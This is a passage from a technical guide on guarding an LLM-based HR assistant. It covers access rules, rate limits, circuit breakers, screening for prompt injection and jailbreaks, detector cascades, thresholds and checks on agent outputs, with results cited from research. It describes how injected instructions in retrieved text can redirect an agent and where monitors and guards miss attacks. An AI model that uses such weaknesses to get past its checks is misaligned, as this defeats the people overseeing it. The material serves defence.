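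On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent approved every proposed extension automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every extension, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so review should take little effort, although that share might be higher in an application with less predictable tasks.

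These are strong results, but there is little evidence about attackers who adapt to the defence. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test of a policy-based monitor against such attackers. Progent withstood it, but the test used a single attack template. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results might cause the updates to relax the rules. The solver detects such a change, but this helps only if the approver then refuses it.

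Progent also assumes that the user is honest. If Dana asks for Omar's salary, the model may well write a rule that allows the query, since the task requires it. The company would need to add a fixed rule, which Progent checks first. This rule should forbid access to other teams' records rather than allow access to Dana's, because Progent doesn't apply the task's rules to a call that a fixed rule explicitly allows. Progent's conditions refer only to a call's arguments, so the company's code would also have to fill in the record numbers that Dana may open.

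### Models that turn policy into checks

An older approach has a model interpret the policy again for each case. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a checking agent that reads a policy in ordinary language along with the acting agent's input and output. It plans the check, then writes and runs a short program to carry it out. Worked examples from earlier cases guide both the plan and the code, and a toolbox supplies functions, such as one that checks access.

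Xiang and colleagues tested it on an agent that answers questions from hospital records. Each of the 316 cases paired a question with one of three roles: physician, nurse or general administrator. In 162 cases the question required data the role could not see, and in the other 154 it did not. The table gives the errors with GPT-4 as the underlying model, calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Forbidden requests missed, of 162 | Permitted requests refused, of 154 |
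| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access rules in the acting agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 15 | 45 |
| Separate prompted model | 97.5% | 0 | 8 |
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 4 | 0 |

Putting the rules in the acting agent's prompt was clearly the worst option. The agent then answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly, down from 100%. This is good evidence for a separate check. The case for generated code is weaker. GuardAgent was more accurate overall than the prompted model, but it missed four forbidden requests, while the prompted model missed none. For payroll data, a company might prefer eight false refusals to four leaks. GuardAgent's advantage also shrank as the models improved, from 6.3 percentage points with Llama 3 to 0.7 with Llama 3.3.

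In one case, a nurse's question required both medication and diagnosis data. The prompted model added the diagnosis database to the list of databases a nurse could open, whereas GuardAgent's program compared the request with the actual list. A fixed rule could make the same comparison without a model rewriting the code each time. If 100 of the HR assistant's daily requests sought someone else's pay, GuardAgent would let two or three through at its miss rate, while a rule at the payroll server would let none through as long as the organisation chart was correct. GuardAgent also received the acting agent's final answer, so in this test it could stop the user from seeing the data but not the agent from retrieving it.

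Later systems still translate policies from ordinary language, but only once, before any requests arrive. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have a model draft Cedar rules from a policy document, the agent's instructions and its tool definitions. Cedar's software rejects drafts with errors or contradictions, another model checks whether the rules match the original text, and the first model revises them. At run time, the policy engine decides without a model. If the engine or the code around it has an error, the system denies the request, which is the right choice for payroll records.

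Mondl and colleagues used another benchmark of medical-records tasks, for which earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy and coded 23 of the rules by hand. The generated rules covered more of the policy. They blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs in which the agent broke none of the 23 hand-coded rules. But they also blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before any change. In live use the agent could ask for confirmation and continue, but replaying old runs can't show whether it would. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

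*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a model to check the policy while the agent works. Code blocks any tool that changes something until the model authorises it. The model may do so only if facts from other tools confirm every condition in the policy, and the user has consented where the policy requires it. This suits conditions that are hard to code, but the model can authorise a tool by mistake. For salaries, the company already has a rule that code can apply, so adding a model would only add errors.

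### Broad roles and stale permissions

A policy engine can apply a rule correctly and still give access to the wrong person. Suppose the HR company has 20,000 employees, including 1,500 managers. A rule that lets anyone with the role "manager" read payroll records permits 1,500 × 20,000, or 30 million, combinations of manager and record. If each employee has one manager, only 20,000 of these are justified. Cedar's analysis might not find anything wrong, because the rule is consistent and denies access to most people. The company needs a rule based on the relationship between the manager and the employee, like the one that stopped Dana.

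Narrow rules can block legitimate access. When Dana is on holiday, her deputy may need to see the team's records, but a rule based on the organization chart will block the request. A grant with an end date solves this without giving the same access to everyone in the deputy's role.

Permissions can also become outdated. If Dana moves to another team on Monday and HR updates the chart on Friday, she can see her old team's salaries for four more days and can't see her new team's. Storing the list of her team's members in her credential adds another delay, because the list stays the same until the credential expires. Looking up the current chart before every query avoids this delay but requires an extra lookup. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that when someone revokes a permission during a long task, the change must interrupt the agents already working. Stopping the main agent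 may not be enough, because agents it has delegated to can keep running.

Missing data can be equally harmful. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error. If the rule that permits access fails because Omar's record lacks a manager, Cedar denies the request, which is safe. But suppose a second rule forbids access to records under a legal hold. If that rule fails because the field for the hold is missing, Cedar ignores it, and another rule may let the request through. The company should therefore test its rules on incomplete records as well as complete ones.

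### What the checking agents may do

Least privilege applies to checking agents too, and they usually need fewer rights than the acting agent. The salary rule can run without reading any salaries. The classifier that looks for abuse and injections reads the most hostile material in the application, so it should have no tools, no network access and no login of its own. The model that checks emails doesn't need permission to send them. A checker that runs code written by a model, as GuardAgent does, needs an isolated environment where that code can't reach the payroll database.

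Suppose a checker has to recognise salaries that the user isn't allowed to see. It can call a small service that takes a name and a figure and answers yes or no. This is better than giving the checker the user's rights, which wouldn't let it recognise the salaries, or the whole payroll file, which would create another confused deputy. The service should accept calls only from the checker and limit their number, since anyone who could query it freely could find a salary by repeated guessing. The checker should also choose its reason for blocking from a fixed list, because a reason such as "this draft reveals that Omar earns 61,000" would leak the salary.

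Most checkers need only the power to block. An attacker who fools a checker that can only block can cause false refusals or misses, but can't obtain a right that the access rules deny. No checker should be able to edit its own policy. Microsoft's toolkit assigns agents to privilege levels by a trust score out of 1,000, and by default an agent that scores at least 900 can modify policies. mosiddi presents earning privileges this way as least privilege, but a good record doesn't show that an agent needs a right. For example, a classifier that has screened messages flawlessly for a year still has no reason to change the rules. The company can and should configure these levels.

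### Token buckets

Access rules determine what Dana may do, but not how often. An hourly counter is the simplest limit, but it doesn't prevent bursts. With a limit of 130 requests an hour, a faulty script could send 130 in the last second of one hour and another 130 in the first second of the next.

The token bucket algorithm avoids this. Each account has a bucket of tokens, or credits, which have nothing to do with the tokens that a language model processes. The bucket has a maximum capacity, it refills at a steady rate, and each request costs one credit. If there isn't a whole credit left, the application refuses the request or makes it wait. With a capacity B and a refill rate of r credits a second, the number of requests that can pass in t seconds is at most

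B + r × t

Suppose each employee's bucket holds 10 credits and gains one every 30 seconds. Dana can ask ten questions in quick succession and then one every half minute. If a script sends one request a second from her account, the first ten succeed. The bucket has regained only 0.3 of a credit by then, so the application refuses further requests until the 30-second mark, when one more passes. In the first minute, 11 of the script's 60 requests succeed. At most 10 + 120 = 130 requests can pass in a full hour, as with the counter, but never more than ten at once.

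If all 20,000 employees used their full allowance, the assistant would receive 2.6 million requests in an hour, so the company also needs a bucket for the whole application. If several copies of the gateway run side by side, they must share their counts. Otherwise, five copies would allow each employee five times the limit.

### Budgets for model tokens and tool calls

Counting requests works only if each uses about the same amount of resources. A question about leave might use 3,000 model tokens and one database query. A request to compare leave across a large department might use 400,000 model tokens and 200 queries, but each request uses one credit. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* recommends separate limits on requests, model tokens and open connections, because a retry loop produces many requests, difficult reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research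 session can hold a connection open with little traffic. The HR assistant should also count tool calls, since the payroll server has to answer each one.

The length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it, so the application can set a maximum length, deduct that amount in advance, and return the unused part afterward.

Limits per user prevent one person from using too much over time, and a budget per task caps how much a single request can use. The company might allow each task 15 tool calls and 50,000 model tokens, with no refill. Agents that take over part of a task should draw on the same budget, or the acting agent could get a new allowance every time it delegated. The company should also reserve enough tokens for the final checks. Otherwise a task that used up its budget might fail just before the end or deliver its answer unchecked.

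Budgets can also protect data. An HR adviser may have a good reason to open any one payroll record but not to open all 20,000 in an afternoon. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorisation for agents. Cedar alone can't enforce such limits because it evaluates each request separately. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language based on Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the policy engine keeps the record of these events. A Dogwood rule could stop the adviser at the twentieth record, or allow an email only to an address that an earlier lookup returned. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a new module for its toolkit, the application instead passes the relevant history to the policy engine with each request.

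Rules that depend on past events are harder to run. InfoQ (2026) reports that Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log, and that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions about past events. Agents also make calls in parallel, which can break a rule that works when calls arrive one at a time. If a task has one tool call left and the agent makes two at once, the application may check both before deducting either, and allow both. To prevent this, it has to check the remaining count and deduct the call in a single step before running each call.

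The checks also use resources. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content can overload guards built on language models, so these guards need their own limits.

### Circuit breakers

Retries can make a fault worse by multiplying the load on the failing system. Suppose the payroll database stops responding. The tool's code tries each query three times, the payroll agent calls the tool three times, and the agent above that calls the payroll agent three times. One employee's question then causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries. The assistant receives about 69 requests a minute. If a third of them need payroll data, the failing database gets about 620 queries a minute instead of 23.

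A circuit breaker is code that counts recent failures and "opens" to block further calls when there are too many. It might open after five failures in 30 seconds and then reject every payroll query immediately for a minute. After that, it lets one query through as a test. If the query succeeds, the breaker closes and calls go through normally again; if it fails, the breaker stays open for another minute. During a long outage, the database receives about one query a minute, and employees are told right away that payroll is unavailable. Microsoft's toolkit includes circuit breakers for agents, along with simulated tool timeouts and model failures for testing how the system responds.

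Some loops produce no errors. The email agent might ask the payroll agent to confirm a recipient, and the payroll agent might respond by asking the email agent to confirm the purpose. Every message succeeds, so a circuit breaker that counts failures never opens. The application also needs to count exchanges between the same two agents and repeated calls with the same arguments. The task's budget limits the loop if neither count detects it.

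A check can also start a loop. By default, Progent responds to a blocked call by prompting the agent to try other tools or arguments. This often helps the agent finish a legitimate task, but it also gives a bad action more chances to pass. If a prompted check misses 5% of bad emails, independently for each draft, the probability that at least one of ten bad drafts gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Stopping after three drafts reduces this to about 14%. Real drafts resemble one another, so the true figures would differ. The company should still end the task or call in a person after a few blocks.

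### Limits on shared accounts

Limits can also block people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the HR company's warehouse has one terminal with a single login for all its workers. At the end of a shift, 40 of them ask about their leave within five minutes. The bucket starts with 10 credits and gains 10 more in that time, so the application refuses half of the requests. A larger bucket would help, but one person at the terminal could then use all its credits.

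AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) shows how to give groups of users different limits according to their identity and role. Having warehouse workers identify themselves with a badge is better than giving the warehouse its own group, because each worker would then have a separate rate limit. The assistant could also show each worker the right leave balance, which it can't do with a shared login.

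The assistant becomes a shared account if it calls the payroll server under its own name. The server then counts all 20,000 employees as one user, and a few heavy users can exhaust the request limit for everyone. A credential that names both the employee and the assistant lets the server count each person separately.

Breakers that apply to a whole agent have a similar weakness. Microsoft's toolkit restricts an agent's capabilities when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. On an ordinary day, 500 (0.5%) of the HR assistant's 100,000 requests break company policy. If each request led to one action and blocked attempts counted toward the rate, a single employee could push it above 1% with about 510 forbidden requests. The token bucket would allow that many in a little over four hours, and the toolkit would then restrict the assistant for everyone. Counting violations per user as well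 would let the company restrict that employee first.

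## Screening what comes in

The assistant's model reads the text of every request that passes the access and rate checks, as well as every document and query result the assistant fetches. The HR company planned to use one classifier to look for both abuse and injected instructions. This can work, but the classifier needs different information depending on where the text came from.

### User messages and retrieved text

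Users are supposed to give the assistant instructions, so when Dana writes "email my leave balance to my manager", the screener can't treat the instruction itself as suspicious. It has to look for things the company doesn't allow, such as abuse or jailbreaks (messages worded to make a model ignore its rules).

The risk with retrieved text is indirect injection, where the instructions come from someone other than the user. Messages from other agents carry the same risk, since those agents may pass on text they have read.

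A guard that does well on one kind of attack may do badly on another. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of jailbreak guards, tested LLM-based guards on 203 injection samples and found their ability to filter them "modest at best". *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 caught essentially none of the jailbreaks it was tested on, because its 14 categories cover harmful content rather than attempts to manipulate a model.

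### What each screener should receive

The simplest test for retrieved text is whether it contains any instructions. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) includes a screening prompt that classifies text as unsafe if it contains instructions. The prompt doesn't include the user's request. According to *AlignSentinel* (2026), existing detectors typically work on the same principle. This test wouldn't work for the HR assistant, because a leave policy consists largely of instructions.

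Suppose a policy document contains the sentence "Email the completed form to the employee's manager." If Dana has asked the assistant to submit her leave request, the sentence is useful guidance. If she has only asked how many days she has left, following it would send an email that nobody requested. A screener that receives only the document cannot distinguish the two cases.

*AlignSentinel* therefore compares a tool's response with the user's prompt, and the user's prompt with the application's standing instructions. It flags instructions that conflict with the higher authority and leaves the others alone. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor the user's task, the untrusted text and the acting model's response, and treats any work beyond the task as a sign of injection. Similarly, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) generates legitimate user requests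 as well as injected instructions for its training data. For the HR assistant, the inputs could be:

| Text to screen | What the screener also receives | What it has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee's message | The company's standing instructions | Does the message ask for something the assistant may not do? |
| Document or query result | The employee's request | Does the text direct the assistant to do something outside that request? |
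| Message from another agent | The employee's original request, the sender's role | Is this instruction part of the employee's task? |

The last row uses the original request because the sending agent may already have followed an injected instruction. The screener for query results will also read payroll data unless the application redacts it first.

Comparing text with the request doesn't always show whether an instruction is safe to follow. If Dana writes "do whatever this document says", every instruction in the document fits her request, and only a later check on the proposed action can help. The comparison also has to wait until the assistant retrieves the document, because there is no request to compare it with when someone uploads it. A check at upload can still catch text that would be suspicious in any context.

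Long documents are difficult even for purpose-built detectors. *LongPIBench* (2026) used one attack method to test nine of them on several tasks, including résumé screening. In that task, three detectors flagged at least 99% of harmless résumés, and two others missed every attack. The remaining four were more useful, but two missed 42% and 45% of attacks, and two flagged 35% and 41% of harmless résumés. A company that wants to screen job applications should test a detector on its own documents before relying on it.

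### Cascades and their delay

Sending every message to a large model would be slow, so developers often arrange the checks as a cascade, in which cheap checks come first and only unsettled cases go on. Suppose the HR company's rules take 1 ms and settle 20% of requests, for example the fixed messages that the assistant's own menu buttons produce. The other 80% go to a classifier that takes 20 ms. It leaves 2% of all requests unsettled, and these go to a prompted language model that takes 600 ms. The expected delay is each stage's time multiplied by the share of requests that reach it:

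1 + 0.80 × 20 + 0.02 × 600 = 1 + 16 + 12 = 29 ms

Some people wait much longer than the average, because about 2,000 requests a day pass through all three stages and take 621 ms. The average also depends heavily on the share of requests that reach the model, and would rise to 77 ms if that share were 10% instead of 2%.

The classifier needs two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and escalates the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes a cascade of this form, with a probe on a model's hidden states as the first stage and a prompted language model as the second.

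Majhi and colleagues built a three-stage cascade called GuardChain. Its first stage consists of text patterns, its second is a classifier based on word and character frequencies, and its third is a small neural network with 130 million parameters. The classifier escalates scores between 0.35 and 0.65. On 5,924 prompts from familiar sources, the rules settled 17.7%, the classifier 80.4% and the neural network 1.9%. The cascade still did worse than its own last stage:

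| | Mean delay | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 49.4 ms | 96.8 |
| Neural network alone | 24.3 ms | 96.0 |
| Three-stage cascade | 32.8 ms | 91.1 |

The delay comes from the classifier, which takes twice as long on an ordinary processor as the neural network does on a graphics processor (GPU), so avoiding the network saves no time. The rules probably lowered the F1, which fell to 90.9 when Majhi and colleagues put them in front of the classifier. A simpler classifier took 3.4 ms and would have escalated less than 8% of prompts. By the formula above, a cascade built on it would average about 5 ms.

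In general, a cheap stage that takes time *t* and passes on a share *p* of cases reduces the average delay only if

*t* < (1 − *p*) × time of the expensive stage

Chen (2026) reports another close case in *COGNIT-Guard*. In a live test with 130 prompts, the first stage settled 123 in an average of 38.9 ms. The other seven went on to a deeper model and took an average of 89.5 ms, which brought the overall average to 41.6 ms. The deeper model needs only 21.8 ms by itself, but sending a prompt to it added 28.8 ms in the live system, so sending every prompt there the same way would take about 51 ms. Developers should therefore measure the whole path, including the transfer between components, before deciding whether a cascade is worthwhile.

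### Confident mistakes in the first stage

A cascade escalates cases that the early stage classifies with low confidence, so it doesn't correct that stage's high-confidence errors. Majhi and colleagues tested this on 3,196 attacks from five sources that the classifier had not seen in training. The rules and the classifier together let 2,307 of them (72%) through. The neural network caught only 397 of those, so 60% of all the attacks still passed.

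The paper describes all 2,307 as confident mistakes. That can't be quite right, since the neural network recovered some of them, but clearly most never reached it. By itself, the network caught 97.5% of the attacks. This comparison probably makes the network look better than it is, because it also wrongly flagged 42 of the test's 100 harmless prompts. In addition, every test used the same version of the network, so its training data may have included prompts from the "unfamiliar" sources.

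*Escalate or Close* (2026) provides similar evidence from web security. It put lightweight filters in front of a stronger model that caught 99% of one unfamiliar family of web attacks by itself. When the filters forwarded the most suspicious fifth of the traffic, the whole system caught 19% of these attacks with one filter and 79% with another. With a rule set trained on no attacks, it caught 97%, because the rules forwarded unusual traffic rather than traffic that resembled earlier attacks. But the rule set performed poorly on attacks that looked like ordinary traffic.

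Widening the band of uncertain scores helps somewhat. In GuardChain, escalating scores within 0.15 of the midpoint instead of 0.05 raised F1 on the unfamiliar sources from 47.8 to 57.3 and added about 3.5 ms to the average delay. The HR company could also send the last stage a random sample of the messages the classifier confidently allowed, to estimate how many violations it misses.

### Why most flags are wrong

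Suppose the company finds a screener that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate requests. On an ordinary day it would produce

- correct flags: 95% of 500 = 475
- false flags: 1% of 99,500 = 995

Only 32% of the 1,470 flags are correct. Legitimate requests outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so the screener's small error rate on legitimate requests produces more flags than its high detection rate on violations. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows how strongly this ratio affects the share of flags that are correct. For one detector, that share would be about 89% with nine harmless inputs for each injection, but only 7% with 999.

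Published detectors can be much worse than the invented one. Majhi and colleagues ran two existing guards on their familiar prompts without further training and found opposite errors. The table applies their error rates to the HR company's traffic:

| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Misses a day | False flags a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa injection detector | 39.0% | 9.5% | 195 | about 9,400 |
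| Granite Guardian | 4.8% | 64.5% | 24 | about 64,200 |
| Invented screener | 5% | 1% | 25 | 995 |

Neither guard would be usable for blocking, and average accuracy would hide the difference between them. Real HR messages would probably be easier to recognise as harmless than the benchmark's prompts, but some would be hard. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for each correct one.

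Detectors held to a strict limit on false flags can miss most attacks instead. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) adjusted several injection detectors to flag 1% of harmless text, and they then caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. At the best of these rates, the HR company would stop about 62 violations a day and make 995 false refusals. The paper concludes that none of the methods supports autonomous blocking on its test mixture, which combined several benchmarks and consisted mostly of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that one widely available guard caught nothing on the paper's hardest cases at the same limit. Standards for deployment were already strict. *PromptShield* (2025) doubted that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

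The HR company shouldn't let the hypothetical screener block every request it flags, since two out of three refusals would be mistakes. Having people review the flags isn't practical either, because 1,470 flags a day at two minutes each would take 49 hours. A flag can instead trigger a milder response, such as answering without access to payroll or email, or asking the employee to confirm what she wants. If the flag concerns a retrieved passage, the assistant can leave that passage out and answer from the rest. Widely used documents need some care, because one false flag on the leave policy could affect everyone who asks about leave that day.

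Another option is to screen only the requests where a mistake would matter. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which makes the same calculation for fake audio and video, points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions raises the share of attacks among the cases checked. Suppose 20,000 of the HR assistant's requests involve payroll queries or emails, and 400 of the 500 violations are among them. The same screener would then correctly flag 380 violations and wrongly flag 196 other requests, so 66% of its flags would be correct. The remaining 100 violations would go unscreened, which is acceptable only if they can do little harm.

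The company could also give flagged requests a second check. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows how this changes the odds that a flag is correct:

odds after both checks = odds of a violation × L₁ × L₂

Here L is a check's detection rate divided by its false-flag rate. The HR company starts with odds of 1 to 199, and its screener has an L of 95/1 = 95. If the second check confirms 90% of true violations and 5% of false flags, its L is 90/5 = 18. The odds become 95 × 18 / 199, or about 8.6 to 1, so about 90% of the remaining flags are correct. False refusals fall from 995 to about 50, while misses rise from 25 to about 72.

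This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, and *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model tend not to. The second check should therefore use a different model or different information, such as the employee's role.

### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an input is flagged. A higher threshold reduces false refusals but increases misses. The default of 0.5 is often a poor choice. In *From Detection to Decision*, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds.

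Different risks also need different thresholds. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) proposed a set of small classifiers for a bank's chatbot, each returning a probability for one risk, so that the bank could set a separate threshold for each. Majhi and colleagues' cascade used the same margin for toxic language as for jailbreaks, escalating any sample that scored within 0.15 of the threshold. Because the classifier's best threshold for toxic language was itself 0.15, the cascade escalated every score from 0 to 0.30, which covered 99.5% of the toxicity samples.

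If the score is a reliable probability *p* that the request is a violation, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss), and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false refusal). Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false refusal / (cost of a false refusal + cost of a miss)

If HR considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false refusal, the assistant should block any input with more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being harmful.

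This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 are violations. A common measure is the expected calibration error. It groups cases by the screener's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Chen trained a 322-million-parameter model on Chinese questions about law and compliance and reduced this error to 1.12%, compared with 13.11% for a conventional classifier.

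Good calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to traffic with a different proportion of violations. Chen's test set was 61% violations, while the HR company's traffic is 0.5%. Suppose a screener calibrated on an even mix of violations and harmless messages gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is a violation. At the HR company's rate, the same score means odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of 4.3%, just below HR's threshold for blocking. This calculation assumes that the HR traffic differs from the test set only in its proportion of violations.

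In a cascade, a second threshold determines how confident the first stage must be to settle a case. Chen tried several values on 635 prompts:

| Confidence required | Sent to the deeper model | Correct verdicts | Harmless prompts flagged | Average computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% | 10.5 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% | 11.5 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0% | 14.3 ms |
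| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0% | 17.4 ms |
| 1.00 | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% | 21.8 ms |

Raising the requirement from 0.70 to 0.80 eliminated the false flags, and raising it further mostly added time. These times are lower than those in the live test because they exclude preparing the text for the first stage.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test contained only 238 harmless prompts. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in *n* cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Here that is 1.3%, which would mean nearly 1,300 false refusals a day in the HR assistant. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 harmless messages with no false flags, and it should take them from its own traffic. On a broader safety test, Chen's specialised model was right only 56.8% of the time, and mixing general examples into its training raised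 this to 65.1%.

### Current speeds

Until recently, guards that reasoned before deciding, such as GuardReasoner, were too slow to use on every message because they wrote out their reasoning first. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to reason in its hidden states, without producing text. A separate small model can write an explanation afterwards on request. The F1 scores below are averages over three tasks: recognising harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.

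| Guard | Parameters | Time to verdict | Extra time for an explanation | Mean F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REALGUARD | 1 billion | 27 ms | 218 ms | 82.9 |
| REALGUARD | 3 billion | 49 ms | 224 ms | 84.3 |
| REALGUARD | 8 billion | 57 ms | 245 ms | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 792 ms | Included | 84.0 |
| ThinkGuard | 8 billion | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 78.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74 ms | Not offered | 81.7 |

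The explanations could help HR answer an employee who complains about a refusal, but they may not give the real reason for the verdict. Liu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision. The speeds can be compared only within one study. WildGuard took 74 ms here, where the guards processed eight inputs at a time, but 418 ms in the tests by Majhi and colleagues, where it processed one input at a time.

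Faster guards weaken the case for letting a lightweight classifier clear most messages. The HR company's rules leave 80% of requests unsettled. If these went straight to a guard that takes 57 ms, the average delay would be 1 + 0.80 × 57, or about 47 ms. Few employees would notice the extra 18 ms compared with the original cascade while waiting for a written answer. The cost is also modest, since Majhi and colleagues put a suitable GPU server at about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, and one server should be enough for an average of 69 requests a minute, with some allowance for peaks. At ten million requests a day, the savings from a cascade would matter much more.

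The company could then use its slow prompted model only on messages the guard flags, where a second check prevents the most false refusals. If the guard flags 1.5% of requests, this adds 0.015 × 600 = 9 ms to the average, for a total of about 56 ms.

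## Checking answers and proposed actions

Screening covers only what the model reads. The HR assistant also needs checks on what the model produces, which is either text for an employee or a tool call.

### Answers and actions

An answer can break a company policy, for example by giving legal advice. It can also reveal data the employee may not see, or make a claim that its sources don't support. Detecting each fault requires different evidence. "You have 12 days of leave left" breaks no policy, but a checker needs the query result to tell whether it is true. For an answer about the leave policy, a checker can split it into claims and look for a passage that supports each one. If employees may carry over five days with their manager's approval, the answer "you can carry over five days" is only partly supported.

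A proposed action is in one way easier to check than an answer, because a tool call has named arguments, such as a recipient and an attachment, which code can compare with the company's records. But the check has to finish before the tool runs, because the application can't take back an email, whereas it can correct a wrong answer about leave with a second message.

Actions need their own check, because an answer can be acceptable even when the action it reports is not. For example, the assistant could email the whole salary file to Dana's manager and then tell Dana, accurately and politely, that it has sent the email.

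### What the checker needs to see

A checker usually needs context to judge an output. For example, "Omar earns 61,000" is a proper answer if his manager, Lee, asked, but a leak if Dana did.

In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps a safety checker to see the user's prompt as well as the model's response. They used a jailbreak to put 390 harmful questions to GPT-3.5, five times each. Without added checks, the attack success rate was 55.7%. Llama Guard reduced it to 29.4% when it received only the response, and to 21.3% when it also received the prompt.

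However, the request may contain the attack. Zeng and colleagues withheld the original prompt from their checkers because a jailbreak that fooled the acting model might fool them too. The HR company can partly avoid this by taking some of the context from its own records, as its salary rule does. The login session shows who is asking, and the list of past tool calls shows what the assistant has done.

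The check also depends on how much context the expert receives. Kachuee and colleagues give the expert that checks actions in MAS-Guard at most the last 16 messages, and they leave the arguments of the proposed call out of its prompt. If Dana asked for an email 20 messages ago, the expert might no longer see her request. If she asked for an email with her leave balance and the model attached a salary file, the expert would see her request but might not see the attachment. The HR company's check on emails therefore needs the full draft and the request that led to it, however old the request is.

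### Holding an answer or streaming it

Chat applications often stream an answer, displaying each word as the model produces it. An application that checks the complete answer can't do this, because it must hold the text until the check finishes. Suppose the HR assistant writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes 0.6 seconds. An employee who asks for a 300-token explanation of parental leave would see nothing for 6.6 seconds.

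The application could instead check the answer in blocks of 50 tokens and release each block once it passes. The first text would appear after 1.6 seconds, and the last would still appear after 6.6 seconds because the application can check each block while the model writes the next. But this takes six checks instead of one. If each check reads the whole answer so far, the checker processes 50 + 100 + … + 300 = 1,050 answer tokens instead of 300.

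Checking in blocks is also less reliable, because the meaning of a passage can depend on what follows. A block that ends with "you can carry over five days" looks unsupported if the words "with your manager's approval" are in the next block. Conversely, the application may show the harmless first half of an answer before the second half turns it into a disclosure. It can then remove the text, but the employee may have read it.

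The HR company could stream explanations of the leave policy and hold every answer that follows a payroll query. Most held answers would be short. For example, a 20-token statement of a leave balance takes 0.4 seconds to generate, so the employee would wait about a second. Proposed actions should always be held, since a partial tool call is of no use to anyone.

### AutoDefense: dividing one judgement among agents

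AutoDefense holds a finished answer and divides the decision about it among several prompted models. Zeng and colleagues designed it for small open models that had trouble following long instructions, so each agent gets one short task:

1. An intention analyser reads the answer and describes its apparent purpose.
2. A prompt analyser infers which plain questions could have produced the answer. It never sees the jailbreak, and a safety-trained model may recognise harm more easily in a plain question.
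3. A judge reads both analyses and decides whether the answer is valid.

A coordinator prompts each agent in turn. If the judge rejects the answer, the application replaces it with a fixed refusal. In the two-agent version, a single analyser does the first two steps. In the one-agent version, one model does all three steps in a single response.

Zeng and colleagues tried nine models as checkers and measured false refusals on 1,000 ordinary requests and answers. The table gives the results for five of the models.

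| Model used as checker | Attack success with one → two → three agents | False refusals with one → two → three agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 9.4% → 8.8% → 8.0% | 9.2% → 6.6% → 6.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 10.9% → 3.5% → 3.1% | 17.2% → 40.3% → 37.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 11.7% → 10.9% → 6.1% | 3.0% → 5.3% → 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% → 12.9% → 14.0% | 4.4% → 1.0% → 1.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 12.3% → 22.0% → 22.8% | 4.0% → 0.4% → 0.6% |

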